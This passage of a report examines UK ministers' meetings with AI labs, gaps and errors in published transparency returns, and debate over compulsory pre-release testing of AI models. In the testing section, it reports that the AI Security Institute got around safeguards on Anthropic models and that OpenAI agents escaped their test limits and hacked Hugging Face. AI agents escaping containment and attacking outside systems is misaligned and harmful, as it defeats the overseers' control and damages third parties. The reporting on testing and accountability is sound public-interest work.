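Ministers remained reluctant to say which companies had given access to which models. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same as DeepMind, which had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary", the phrase Donelan had used two years earlier.

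### Should testing be compulsory?

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the voluntary system did not give the institute a veto over releases. In a Lords exchange that June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted a statutory power to delay or block such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

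Access became uncertain in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies". Clegg had made much the same argument in 2024, but now a government backed it. A memorandum between a lab and British ministers could do little about that, and a British law might not help either, unless it made testing a condition of selling a model in the UK.

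MPs were still asking about a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, published in August 2026, Ritchie was still urging the new prime minister to deliver it. Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing that month but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee that had questioned Donelan in 2023, wrote to him on 4 September after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

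The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the question more directly when it invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence in October. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed, among possible questions, whether pre-release safety testing should be "legally mandatory". Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, at a hearing on 30 November and called for "a new conversation about AI", according to the exchange Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham's main proposal was a G20 deal in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

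## What do the published records leave out?

DSIT gave "Meeting on AI" as the whole purpose of six of Donelan's one-to-one meetings in August and September 2023: two with Darktrace and one each with DeepMind, Anthropic, Professor Adam Beaumont and a person called Jade Leung. That description could cover model testing, an invitation to the Bletchley summit or a plan to open an office in London.

The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' gifts (given and received), travel, hospitality received and meetings* now tells departments to state the key topics and the policy or law affected, and to avoid phrases such as "general discussion". Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) dates the first publication of these standards to December 2023, too late for the August entries. But Donelan's later entries are hardly better. The entry for her March 2024 meeting with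 Anthropic, "To discuss AI Safety", gives a subject but no policy. The form had room for more detail, since in the same return DSIT described a meeting between the science minister, Andrew Griffith, and a health data company as being about "what can be done to expedite the timelines for getting drugs to market".

Names are missing because the guidance tells officials to name the organisation and not the people representing it, except for senior media figures. A newspaper's political editor is therefore listed by name and job title, but the head of an AI lab should not be named. Officials departed from this practice when they listed Dario Amodei in Chloe Smith's entry for June 2023. For Donelan's three Anthropic meetings, a reader can't tell whether she met Amodei or a policy adviser. The rules also don't require officials to say how long a meeting lasted or who requested it.

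Some entries for group meetings list no organisations. Donelan's entry for 18 September 2023 describes a "Tech roundtable" on the "UK tech landscape", so any of the three labs could have been there. On 30 October she met the "AI Safety Summit Roundtable Chairs", whom DSIT did not name.

### The missing summit

Donelan has no entry for either day of the Bletchley summit, but other ministers do. George Freeman, then science minister, met the drug company AbbVie on the first day, and Paul Scully, then a junior technology minister, met an investment firm on the second.

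The rules probably explain the gap. Under the April 2024 guidance, speeches and conferences do not automatically count as meetings, and ministers do not normally declare talks with foreign governments. But a conference does count if the minister "took away views and discussion points from attendees" through active engagement, and talks with a foreign government count if an outside organisation is also present. A discussion of testing with companies and governments at Bletchley would therefore seem to count, as would a separate policy conversation there with a lab's chief executive. However, this guidance came after the summit, and the unpublished instructions that officials followed in 2023 may have been looser.

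Officials listed some conferences and left out others. That October they listed Donelan's appearances at a Bloomberg technology summit and at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the Bletchley summit. Oddly, they omitted the Bletchley summit itself, the largest AI event of her tenure. She may have had no separate company meetings there, or officials may have treated everything at the summit as exempt, and the return is consistent with either explanation.

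DSIT (2024) did record one contact from those days in another file. Angela McLean had an "AI discussion" on 2 November with Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. It may have taken place at the summit, but officials did not record the location.

### Wrong dates and misplaced purposes

DCMS's *Ministerial meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) lists Donelan discussing "DSIT priorities" with a Sunday Telegraph journalist on 03/01/2023, but DSIT did not exist on 3 January. The entry sits among others for 1 March, so an official almost certainly typed the month first. The same mistake would explain two entries dated 03/06/2023, which fit 6 March. Another entry dates a meeting with the Tate galleries to January 2024, months after DCMS published the file.

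A date outside the quarter is easy to spot, but the entry for 03/01/2023 is harder to catch because 3 January falls inside the quarter and a spreadsheet would sort it there without warning. These mistakes survived at least one round of corrections. The update log on DCMS's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings Q4 22/23* (2023) records replacement files with "more accurate data" and a further amendment to the meetings file. The Cabinet Office now requires year-month-day dates to prevent such confusion.

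DSIT's first return contains an official's unfinished note. Chloe Smith's entry for 9 June 2023 reads "Horizon Europe and Pioneer Roundtable - come back to for list". DSIT never added the list, and the note is still in the version it dated 5 December.

A more serious error involves DeepMind, which DSIT listed at a meeting with Griffith on 18 March 2024 alongside drug companies and biology researchers. The stated purpose was "To discuss space policy and the satcoms sector". The purposes here seem to have shifted down two rows, because "To discuss Biosecurity" appears two entries later, beside a group of investors. Freeman had met DeepMind and many of the same organisations the previous September, at the first meeting of the Biosecurity Leadership Council. Anyone searching the department's return for DeepMind would find a discussion of satellites that almost certainly never happened, though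 Donelan's own entries do not show this error.

### People without an employer

The returns don't show whether Jade Leung still worked for OpenAI when she met Donelan on 28 September 2023. Leung had led work on AI governance at the company, and joined the government's AI taskforce at around that time. Her entry matters most for the count of company meetings, because OpenAI's one-to-one meetings with Donelan would rise from one to two if she still worked there. If she had already moved, the meeting was internal and did not belong in the return.

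Officials listed Smith's meeting with Ian Hogarth on 29 June, eleven days after the government had named him as the taskforce's chair, so they could also have listed her even if she was no longer an outsider.

Zoubin Ghahramani was both a Cambridge professor and a vice-president at Google when he met Donelan on 28 February 2023 "To discuss Compute Review". He had chaired that review, an independent study of Britain's computing needs, which the government published a week later. Donelan was therefore probably meeting him as its chair, so counting the meeting as a Google contact would be misleading. It would not add to DeepMind's total either way, because Google had not yet merged his research division with DeepMind.

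The records also give no affiliation for Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and a technology investor, who met Donelan on 20 April 2023. The meeting's stated purpose was "DSIT priorities", so it is unclear which of his interests he came to discuss.

### How late were the returns?

Donelan met DeepMind on 24 August 2023. DSIT first disclosed the meeting 146 days later, on 17 January 2024, in *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel, meetings, July to September 2023* (2024). The return was about two and a half weeks late by the three-month deadline in the later guidance.

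The return for April to June 2023 took longer to publish. The open-data index, DSIT's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations*, dates the file 21 November 2023, nearly three weeks after the Bletchley summit, and it probably first appeared then. DSIT's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel, meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) shows a later update on 5 December, which corrected travel costs.

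| Meeting | Date | Date on the return | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 26 April 2023 | 21 November 2023 | 209 |
| DeepMind | 24 August 2023 | 17 January 2024 | 146 |
| DeepMind and OpenAI | 9 October 2023 | 21 March 2024 | 164 |
| Anthropic | 6 March 2024 | 29 August 2024 | 176 |

The last two dates are those of the current versions, so the actual waits may have been shorter.

If the index date is right, no return covering Donelan's meetings after March 2023 was public before the summit. The culture department's file, available by August, listed two of her eight pre-summit meetings with the three labs, both with DeepMind. The other six, including every meeting with Anthropic and OpenAI, were still unpublished on 30 October, so the campaigners who wrote to Sunak that day to complain about the influence of large companies could not have used the returns to check their complaint.

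DSIT was a new department, which may partly explain the delay. But DCMS published its *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meeting Q1 23/24* (2023), covering the same three months of 2023, on 19 October. DSIT also published its permanent secretaries' meetings for July to September by 14 December (DSIT, 2023), a month before it published its ministers' meetings.

### Contacts recorded elsewhere, or nowhere

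Anyone tracing the labs' access to government needs several sets of files. Sunak's meetings as prime minister, for example, are in the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' transparency publications*.

Senior officials' meetings are published in separate returns, which the Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials Transparency Guidance* (2024) limits to permanent secretaries, directors general, finance and commercial directors, and directors in charge of the government's major projects. Most directors and everyone below them are outside the rules, and that would include most of the people working out the practical details of model access. Even the published entries can be nearly useless. DSIT gave the same general purpose, digital and technology policy priorities, for all nineteen of Emran Mian's meetings from January to March 2024, although they included meetings with OpenAI, an energy supplier and a record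 company.

The largest gap concerns special advisers, ministers' political aides. DSIT's *Special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings, July to September 2023* lists only their meetings with senior media figures. DSIT's *Special advisers' meetings, July to September 2023* (2024) lists a July 2023 meeting in which a DSIT adviser discussed the digital markets bill with an editor from the Daily Mail's owner. The rules would not have required an entry for the same discussion with Google, so an AI lab could have spoken to Donelan's closest political staff every week without appearing in any list of meetings.

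The returns only partly cover calls and messages. Departments should include video meetings, and audio calls that replace a formal meeting. Transparency International UK points out that the guidance doesn't mention WhatsApp or similar services. Letters and emails aren't meetings, so they don't belong in the returns.

Departments may also leave out a meeting if publishing it would engage exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. The April 2024 guidance lists the exemptions most likely to apply, which protect national security, defence, policy-making and commercial interests. Talks about access to an unreleased AI model could plausibly fall under three of the four. Under the guidance, departments should consider whether careful wording would allow them to publish the meeting. It includes no instruction to add a placeholder if they leave the meeting out, so a meeting missing from the records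 may still have taken place.

### What fuller documents add

Documents about Peter Kyle's meetings in early 2025, released under the Freedom of Information Act, suggest how much a row in the published records leaves out. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* describes them. Kyle met Jack Clark of Anthropic on 6 January and 21 March, and Amodei on 10 February. Anthropic had asked for a meeting with Kyle and the prime minister, Keir Starmer. The topics included AI's demand for energy, future AI summits and Kyle's reasons for renaming the AI Safety Institute.

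The papers also listed three OpenAI representatives, including Sam Altman, at another meeting on 10 February. They showed that Kyle had asked Demis Hassabis for a further conversation about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any task. A minister asking for a conversation is quite different from a company asking for one, and a standard return would not show who made the request.

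Officials redacted parts of these documents, and the topics Tech.eu reported do not include model testing. Even so, similar papers on Donelan's meetings with DeepMind on 22 February 2024 and Anthropic on 6 March would answer several questions that "AI Safety" leaves open. For each meeting, a request could cover the briefing she received beforehand, the attendee list, any note of the discussion and the emails arranging it.

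### Should the government publish more?

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, mainly about what people said in meetings. The exemptions exist so that ministers can discuss unfinished policy and companies can share commercial information, and Donelan cited commercial sensitivity when she declined to tell peers which models the institute was testing. A lab might be less willing to describe the weaknesses of an unreleased model if rivals or hackers could read the notes. The case is much weaker for withholding who attended or publishing the date five months late, and the Kyle papers show that the department could release names and topics while redacting the rest.

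Critics have proposed much the same changes for years. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advised the prime minister on ethics, wanted monthly publication, a searchable central database, clearer descriptions, and coverage of all directors and special advisers. Monthly publication could have made Donelan's August meetings with DeepMind and Anthropic public before the Bletchley summit.

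The Conservative government promised a single database, and the Commons committee on public administration welcomed the plan. But by December 2024, Spotlight on Corruption (2024), an anti-corruption charity, had found no public commitment to it from the new Labour government, which had promised only a register of gifts and hospitality. The government now publishes that register monthly, while according to Transparency International UK, it still published records of meetings quarterly as of June 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) kept the existing rules on naming attendees and exempting meetings.

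Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so an AI company's in-house policy team does not have to join it. The statutory registers in Canada, Germany and Ireland also cover companies' own lobbyists, and they cover written contacts as well as meetings.

Pressure for change grew in 2026. In March the prime minister asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the standards committee's successor, for a review, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government* (2026). Local Government Lawyer reported that research for the review by three campaign groups found returns had become more timely since late 2024 but still had "enormous room for improvement". The commission's conclusions, published on 9 July, called for wider transparency about who lobbies ministers and senior officials, according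 to Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). Its chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote more bluntly that the lobbying system "does not meet the Nolan principle of Openness", one of the seven official standards for public life, in a letter excerpted in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026). By 13 October he was urging the government to speed up reforms, including lobbying regulation, in the commission's *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*.
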